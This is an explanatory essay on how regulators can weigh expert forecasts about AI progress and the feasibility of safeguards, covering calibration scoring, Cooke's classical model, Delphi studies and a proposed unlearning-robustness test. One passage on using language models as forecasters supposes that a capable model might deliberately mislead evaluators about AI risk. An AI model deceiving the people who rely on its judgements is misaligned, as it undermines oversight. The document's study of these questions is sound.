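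Experts usually estimate costs and dates as ranges, and the simplest check is to count how many of their 90% ranges contain the true value. If only seven out of ten do, the expert may just have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated expert would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Such an expert would get five or fewer only about once in 600 times. But anyone can get all ten by giving very wide ranges, so an official should also check how wide they are.

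### Energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares cost forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, who had given probabilities for future costs, and others came from simple models that extended past trends. Some models used Wright's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the cost falls 20% per doubling, for example, three doublings cut it to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting level. The other models used a version of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

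The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer. When Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', despite the experts' worse record.

All the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, most large models of the energy economy have also overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. But Meng and colleagues could study only technologies that had a cost to measure in 2019, which leaves out any that never reached the market, so their results don't establish that experts are too pessimistic about technology in general.

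In a later tournament, experts made the opposite error, expecting two climate technologies to advance faster than they did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The median expert had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they captured 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also too optimistic about both, but by less.

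### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They were asked when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2016 had put the date at 2061, and one in 2022 had put it at 2060. The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

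Changing the question moved the date even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others for the chance that this would happen within a given number of years. The first wording produced a date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away. Other researchers were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. That is about 70 years later than the forecast for tasks, although a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. They noted that only the researchers asked about tasks had been told to assume no major disruption to science, and that those asked about occupations had first considered four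 particular jobs.

The date by which an expert expects a safeguard to exist probably also depends on how the question is worded. An official can ask one group of experts when there will be an even chance that the safeguard exists, and another group how likely it is to exist in five years. If the answers conflict, neither is precise enough to set a deadline.

A headline forecast can also leave out a condition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all desk work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected that agreement by 2050 if it happened at all. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance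 by 2050, while the date alone suggests 50%. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its launch article for the panel, after critics showed that the article misdescribed a question about what panellists would later conclude.

### How AI forecasts turned out

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even leading researchers consistently underestimate progress in their own field. For example, in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on several standard tests, or benchmarks. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, although the website they used limited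 how wide a range could be.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with AI's results on MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

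Longer lists of predictions show a less consistent bias. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts of narrow tasks, such as playing particular games. The experts had expected AI to reach nine of the milestones by then, and Levermore judged that it had publicly reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if they had predicted that everything would take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or come sooner by the same factor (0.29). So the researchers were not very accurate, but they were not clearly biased towards pessimism.

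Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts of that year's progress. Most of them had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the average researcher did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
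| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the tests, too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other two. They also underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Some of the most bullish forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, predicted very rapid progress, and its own forecasters estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that actual progress is 70% to 90% as fast as they predicted.

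Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have been too cautious about what AI will be able to do. In late 2025, the median expert in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved 5. A model that could solve a third of such problems on average would usually solve anywhere from 2 to 8 of the 15, so the result was less precise than it looked. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened.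 Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

#### Who forecasts best?

Steinhardt had suspected, from hallway conversations, that AI researchers were worse than professional forecasters at predicting their own field. Steinhardt (2023) reversed that view in *AI Forecasting*, after the next year's results showed that experts who had made formal forecasts did better than the superforecasters. He thought the experts had done better partly because they had put in more effort and had some money at stake, though people who volunteer forecasts may also be better at forecasting. A regulator should therefore ask experts for written probabilities rather than rely on what they say in passing.

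On the 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. An official who hears a forecast can start by asking what would happen if the current trend continued and why the expert expects something different.

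Regulators may also be able to compare experts' forecasts with those of AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. Two of the leading developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, have a stake in AI rules, so a regulator would want to choose the system and write the questions itself.

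A good short-term forecasting record is not enough to settle a long-term dispute. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had been resolved was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. An expert who predicts next year's AI test scores well may be no better than others at judging whether a safeguard will exist in 2040.

### Does safety progress more slowly than forecasters expect?

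Even if experts often underestimate AI, they may overestimate progress on safeguards, as Steinhardt's contest suggested. It included a test of robustness based on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. An attacker changes the pixels slightly to fool an image classifier, and the score is the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Forecasters expected 70.4% by June 2022, but the best system scored 66.6%. Progress fell short of the forecast on only this one of the four benchmarks, and Steinhardt worried that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety advanced slowly.

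One shortfall of about four percentage points is weak evidence, especially since the result was within the forecasters' 90% range. Steinhardt's 2023 article covered only MATH and MMLU, but later robustness results are consistent with his worry. Researchers didn't pass 70.4% until 2023, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives 71% as the best score before its own experiments. It also concludes that existing techniques could not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The test is part of the difficulty, because in roughly 10% of cases the attack changes an image so much that people no longer think the original label fits.

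Progress on robustness might fall short of forecasts more often than progress in mathematics does, because attackers change their methods to defeat a new defence, whereas nobody changes a mathematics problem to defeat a model that has solved it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that research on attacks had flourished and that other researchers soon showed most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. Anyone who forecast progress from the published results would therefore have expected too much.

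Safety covers far more than resistance to altered images, however, and researchers have trouble measuring the rest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Without a sound measure, nobody can tell whether progress was faster or slower than forecast, so the idea that experts overestimate safety progress is plausible but unproven. Still, a company that has missed its own targets for a safeguard can't expect a regulator to believe its next target just because AI in general has beaten forecasts.

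### The "impossible" rule

According to a popular rule of thumb, a distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. The rule's supporters can cite many such claims that proved wrong, including recent ones about AI. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

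People collected these quotations because they turned out to be wrong. Suppose scientists make 1,000 claims that something is impossible, and 950 are correct. If an author collects the 20 funniest mistakes, every scientist in the collection will be wrong, although the real error rate was 5%. A different selection can make forecasters look too optimistic instead. *2025 in AI predictions* gathers notable forecasts about that year and finds that most overestimated AI, but notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

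Even a complete collection of claims that something can't be built would mislead if the claims had no deadlines. Failed attempts never fully confirm that nobody will ever build it, so a true claim stays open unless someone proves it, and experience settles only the false ones. If a claim has a deadline, experience can also show that it was right.

The error rate also depends on what share of the safeguards are feasible. Suppose experts call 80% of infeasible safeguards infeasible, but also 20% of feasible ones.

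| 100 safeguards | Correct "infeasible" claims | False "infeasible" claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 feasible, 50 infeasible | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 90 feasible, 10 infeasible | 8 | 18 | 69% |

The experts are equally good in both rows, but in the second row the popular rule is true, and most of their "infeasible" claims are false. Even there, the claim is evidence, because it raises the probability of infeasibility from 10% to 31%.

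### What record would give an error rate

A regulator could start such a record with its own consultations. It would have to log every feasibility claim as it arrived, including claims that something can be done, before anyone knew which would make a good story. Each entry would need:

- the standard, cost and date that the speaker had in mind, and a probability;
- a test, agreed in advance, that someone other than the speaker would apply on that date;
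- the speaker's employer and any other stake in the answer;
- a list of serious attempts to build the safeguard.

The regulator would also have to publish how many claims it could not settle. Otherwise, companies that dropped their weakest claims or made them vaguer would look more accurate than they were.

The record would have to be fairly large. If 10 of 50 settled "infeasible" claims proved false, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 claims, the margin would shrink to about 5.5 points. Both margins assume that the claims are independent. Once the record showed how often experts said "infeasible" about safeguards that later arrived and about those that didn't, the regulator could calculate the likelihood ratio instead of guessing it. It could also give more weight to the most accurate experts.

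The 2016 survey that Levermore scored is the closest existing example, because the researchers had forecast a fixed list of milestones before anyone knew the results. But those milestones were AI capabilities, not safeguards. Grace and colleagues did ask one question about a safeguard, whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the researchers who answered, 61% put the chance at 40% or less, and 20% put it above 60%. Scoring those answers in 2028 will require an agreed way to tell a true explanation from one that merely sounds convincing.

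## Structured expert elicitation

A regulator may need years to build a record of settled claims but have only months to decide on a rule. Structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements, gives it estimates it can use sooner. In some versions, the organisers first test every expert on seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists past uses that include studies of food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

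### How an elicitation runs

The organisers first choose experts, ideally people who learned about the subject in different ways and have different stakes in the answer. They then write a question so exact that nobody could dispute the answer once the outcome is known.

The organisers then train the experts, because few of them are used to giving probabilities. They usually ask each expert for three values, from lowest to highest, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. Practice questions show experts whether their ranges are too narrow.

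Each expert then makes a private estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that a famous colleague can't pull the group towards one number. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, each expert gave a facilitator their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of the price change for each type of food. The organisers explained that the best estimate need not lie in the middle of the range, and they showed the group its answers without naming who gave them.

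After seeing the estimates, experts compare their reasons and may revise their own estimates. Two experts who seem to disagree about a safeguard may find that one was thinking of this year's models and the other of models in 2030.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers, which is easy to do badly. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives weight to both ranges. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined probabilities was close to 200.

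### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The Delphi method is a series of anonymous questionnaires. After each round, experts see a summary of the group's ratings and reasons and may change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, say that the method reduces conformity and the influence of status, and removes disagreements caused by misread definitions. But experts may also move their ratings towards the middle just to match the group, in which case the final agreement adds little evidence.

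The IDEA protocol takes its name from its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and make a private estimate, see the others' estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, differs mainly in giving more weight to experts who do well on seed questions.

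| Method | Contact between experts | How the organisers combine answers | Test of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, in writing | Usually a median or average | None |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually an equal-weight average | Optional |
| Cooke's model | Varies | An average weighted by performance | Seed questions |

A regulator could combine these methods by running an IDEA discussion and then applying Cooke's weights to the experts' second estimates.

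### How Cooke's model scores an expert

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

The formulas appear in Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For *N* seed questions, let *s*ₖ be the share of true answers in bin *k* and *p*ₖ the expected share. The mismatch is

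*T* = 2*N* × sum over the four bins of *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. *T* is 0 if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. The organisers read it from a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

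Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For Expert A, the calculation is

*T* = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) = 0.89

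Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seed questions, because the number of answers in each bin must be a whole number. Expert B's 90% ranges missed the true value on seven of the ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 10,000 tries.

Calibration alone would reward experts who learn to give very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. For each seed, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this interval that bin *k* covers, then

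information score = average over the seeds of the sum of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

Suppose the interval for one seed runs from 0 to 100. Expert A states 20, 40 and 70, which gives an information score of 0.39. Expert B states 45, 50 and 55, and scores 1.76.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If those information scores were typical of all ten seeds, A would get 0.83 × 0.39, or about 0.32, and B would get 0.0001 × 1.76, or about 0.0002. Expert A would have more than 99.9% of the total weight. B's ranges look about 4.5 times as informative as A's, but that doesn't make up for a calibration score thousands of times lower.

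The model can also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers score the group's combined forecast on the seed questions as they would an individual expert's, and choose the cut-off that gives the best score.

Such tests exclude many people. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They took 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance could plausibly explain, so some experts are better at answering such questions than others.

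### Do the weights improve the forecast?

The obvious alternative to Cooke's weights is to count every expert equally, which takes less work because nobody has to write seed questions. In an early comparison, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison may have favoured Cooke's method, because the organisers judged the forecasts by the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same seed questions.

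Cross-validation removes part of this problem by using some seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. Ten seeds, for example, can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for testing them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) averaged the results of all such splits for each of 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. By 2020, Cooke's weights had done better in 42 of 49 studies.

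The weighted forecasts did better than the equal-weight forecasts because they were more informative. On the held-out seed questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, the weighted forecasts had about twice the information score of the equal-weight forecasts when at least half the seed questions were used to set the weights. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the score corresponds to making the 90% ranges about half as wide.

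Whether a regulator should accept a higher risk of missing an extreme result to get a narrower range depends on the decision. A narrower range helps in setting a deadline for labelling images. But if the regulator needs to know how often a safeguard against weapons development might fail, missing an extreme result could be much worse than working with a wide range, so weighting the experts equally may be safer.

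Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both comparisons, which still measured success by the method's own formula. Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen tested 14 studies by leaving out one seed at a time, and Cooke's weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

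Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and they illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The test then penalises the forecast for giving the missing tail too low a chance. The arithmetic is right, and it explains why a fair test must leave out more than one seed and average over many splits. It doesn't prove that performance weights would have a large advantage on the questions regulators care about, whose answers nobody knows yet.

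There are also objections to the scoring itself. Bolger and Rowe argue that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids, as noted in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). According to Calleo, critics have also objected that the weights depend heavily on which seeds the organisers choose, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule (one under which experts always do best by stating what they really believe). Cooke answers that his combined score has this property in the long run, over many questions, but that is limited reassurance when there are only ten seeds.

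Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the seeds are independent, but organisers often use the same measure in several regions or years. A single surprise, such as a jump in oil prices, can push many answers into the same bin and give a well-calibrated expert a low score. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

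The simplest correction replaces the number of seeds with this effective number. If Expert B's ten seeds had an effective number of six, B's calibration score would rise about 50-fold, from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which would still be poor.

A regulator without the resources for seed questions can still get much of the benefit of performance weighting by asking experts for ranges and combining them with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues compared how far different forecasts fell from the truth. Averaging the experts' middle values produced typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as using Cooke's performance weights. On these figures, performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, and that comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights.

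### Elicitations about AI

A regulator most needs a tested forecast of whether developers can build a particular safeguard. Researchers have run several elicitations on AI, but none provides such a forecast.

#### A survey of 27 measures

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 specialists, of whom 76 rated 27 measures for reducing four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public safety, and discrimination. For each measure, respondents said how far they agreed that it would be effective, or chose "I don't know" or "Not feasible". Reporting safety incidents drew the most agreement, with 70% to 91% of respondents agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. For independent audits before a model's release,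 the range was 62% to 87%.

Few respondents called any given measure infeasible. The highest share was 9%, for checking customers' identities before giving them access to risky models, followed by 8% for "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Uuk and colleagues concluded that at least 91% of the experts thought each measure technically feasible.

The survey doesn't support so strong a conclusion. For each of the four risks, a quarter or more of the respondents answered "I don't know" about unlearning, and they are counted in the conclusion as thinking it feasible. Respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. For many measures, these assumptions settle in advance much of what a company would dispute. The survey also set no standard, cost or date, so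 an expert who had seen unlearning work once in a laboratory could reasonably leave "Not feasible" unticked.

The written comments were more cautious. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, but some of them called unlearning immature and worried that others could recover the removed knowledge. People in industry received 17% of the invitations but sent only 8% of the replies, or about six people. An official can use the survey as a list of measures worth examining, but shouldn't tell a company that 92% of experts say unlearning can be done.

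#### Two Delphi studies

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that present practices continue, and again assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

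Under present practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate fell from about 22% to 12%.

That drop suggests the experts thought useful safeguards were available, but it doesn't show which ones. The organisers deliberately kept the description of the efforts short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They say they did not ask whether any measure was feasible or would work. They also did not test the experts' accuracy, and they warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues.

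Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. In 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Participants rated how probable and desirable various developments were, and tended to find the most desirable policies unlikely. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI would be desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely.

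An official could easily misread "unlikely" in these answers. It means that governments probably won't do something, which may have nothing to do with whether engineers can do it. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the study also provides little evidence about what companies can build.

#### People and language models estimating cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, came closer to asking questions with numerical answers. They divided the risk from a cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts then estimated how these quantities would change if AI reached given scores on two tests of hacking skill. The experts gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between, a process close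 to the IDEA protocol.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. Because these nine people covered only one of nine attack scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts for the other eight.

The models' probabilities were close to the people's where the two could be compared. But the models often expected AI to increase the quantities less, and they estimated lower total risk. They were also more certain than the people, especially about more capable AI. These results shouldn't reassure anyone, because nobody yet knows which group was right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

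*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should make such estimates. People who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive. Good general forecasters are easier to find but may lack the technical knowledge. Language models are cheap, but asking them about the dangers of AI is circular. A model might share the flaws of the systems being assessed or, if capable enough, have reasons to mislead.

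Seed questions could help with part of this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that simple voting worked well when every model was good, but that weights based on seed questions worked better when some models were unreliable. A regulator could give people and models the same seed questions, provided the answers became known only after the models' training ended. Otherwise a model might remember them. Good scores would still not rule out deliberate deception on the question the regulator needs answered.

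### Turning a vague claim into a question

Suppose a company tells a regulator that "unlearning isn't robust enough to be required". Nobody could score that claim, because it doesn't specify a method, an opponent or a level of robustness. A regulator could replace it with this question:

> By 30 June 2027, a named laboratory will use the winning method from a public contest to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a named model. An outside team will then have two weeks and $20,000 of computing to restore that knowledge. What percentage of the lost score on a fixed, secret set of 500 questions will the team recover?

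If the model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it and 50% after the attack, the team has recovered half of the 40 points lost. The regulator would publish the rules of the contest in advance and decide what happens if the team finds a way to cheat or the laboratory misses the deadline.

Each expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the share of the lost score that attackers would recover. Suppose one expert's estimates are 15%, 60% and 95%, and the regulator would accept a method if attackers recovered no more than 20%. The expert gives a 5% chance to results below 15% and a 45% chance to results between 15% and 60%. Cooke's model spreads the probability evenly within each bin, so results between 15% and 20%, which make up one-ninth of the second bin, get another 5%. This turns the vague claim into a forecast that the method has a 10% chance of meeting the standard.

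A method could pass by ruining the model, so the regulator also needs to ask about damage to the model. It could ask how many points the model will lose on ordinary biology questions, and how likely one method is to meet both limits. Experts should estimate that probability directly, because methods that remove more dangerous knowledge may also do more damage.

#### Choosing the seeds

The best seeds resemble the real question and have answers that the experts can't look up. For unlearning, they might include:

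- the share of lost knowledge that testers recovered from a smaller model, in a trial whose results the regulator has not yet published;
- the same figure for a different unlearning method, tested by another team;
- the number of points that a given method took off a model's score in ordinary chemistry;
- the number of working days that testers will need to break a newly released safeguard, in a trial that ends within three months.

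The regulator might need ten or more seed questions, which are questions with known answers used to weight the experts. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke cross-validated used between 7 and 17, and the weights consistently favoured the more accurate experts only when more than 70% of the seed questions were used to set them.

Seed questions that are too similar cause the problem Calleo describes. If all ten came from one model, an unexpected weakness in that model could lower the score of every expert who had reasonably assumed it was typical. Using several models, methods and testing teams reduces this risk. But questions too far from the subject, such as those about mathematics scores or chip sales, will measure a different skill.

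### What elicitation can't repair

If every expert on a panel holds the same mistaken belief, no set of weights can correct it, because weights only divide influence among the panel's members. Discussion may make matters worse, because experts who hear their own assumption repeated can become more certain of it. Seed questions will expose a shared error only if it also affects the experts' answers to them.

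Structured elicitation does not correct for a biased choice of experts. A panel made up only of company engineers or only of campaigners would produce a precise forecast that reflects its members' bias. If a regulator lets each side nominate some members and publishes the reasons for the final choice, outsiders can at least see which views are missing.

Seed questions are also a poor test of motives. An engineer whose employer opposes a rule has reason to answer them honestly, because under Cooke's method a good score gives more weight to the engineer's answer to the real question. The engineer can then slant that answer, and the question may not be settled for years. To make this harder, the organisers can mix the real question in with seed questions that look much like it, and publicly score the answers to it once the result is known.

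The question regulators need answered may also differ from any seed question that organisers can write. Seed questions need answers soon, while a rule may depend on what developers can do in ten years. The results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that a good short-term record doesn't settle long-term disputes.

Finally, a regulator may ask experts for a judgement when it could run a test instead. Jackson and colleagues think elicitation is growing partly to make up for weak evaluations, and warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty onto personal judgement. In the example above, an outside team could attack today's best unlearning method with the same $20,000 and two weeks of work. The panel would then have to forecast only how much the next generation of methods will improve on the measured result.

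## Boundary organisations in climate, ozone and AI

An elicitation panel usually disbands after delivering its estimates, but a regulator may need advice on the same technology for decades. Many governments get this advice from boundary organisations, which work between science and government and answer to both. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and since February 2026 the United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI that people often compare with it. Engineers on another such body, many of them from the companies concerned, told governments how fast industry could give up the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That body is a closer precedent for judging whether a safeguard is feasible.

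### Guston's three conditions

The political scientist David Guston gave the idea its usual form. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, list three conditions that a boundary organisation has to meet:

1. It gives scientists and officials the chance, and sometimes a reason, to create things that both can use. A patent is one example, because a scientist can use it to show who made a discovery first and a politician can use it to measure what research has produced.
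2. People from both sides take part, along with professional staff who often mediate between them.
3. It answers to science and to government through separate lines of accountability.

A lobby fails the test of accountability because it answers only to the people who pay it. A think tank may do careful research and a ministry's laboratory may employ excellent scientists, but the think tank answers to its board and donors, and the laboratory answers to the ministry. By contrast, the Health Effects Institute, which funds and reviews research on air pollution in the United States, gets its money jointly from the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. Each funder has a reason to object if the other starts to influence the results.

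Guston borrows from principal-agent theory, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. The agent often knows things the principal doesn't, and does things the principal can't observe. Regulators who consult AI researchers have both problems. A boundary organisation has two principals, scientists and ministers. Scientists will stop working for it if it tells ministers only what they want to hear, and ministers will stop funding it if it ignores what they need to know.

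On this theory, a boundary organisation succeeds if it pleases both principals, whether or not it is right. It could please both by avoiding every disputed question. A good reputation doesn't guarantee survival either. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was respected and politically neutral, but Republicans abolished it in 1995 after winning a majority, mainly to show that they were serious about cutting spending.

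In 2003, David Cash and colleagues proposed three tests for the information that boundary organisations produce. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as credible if it meets scientists' standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, salient if it helps decision-makers, and legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and took account of different people's values and interests. Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*.

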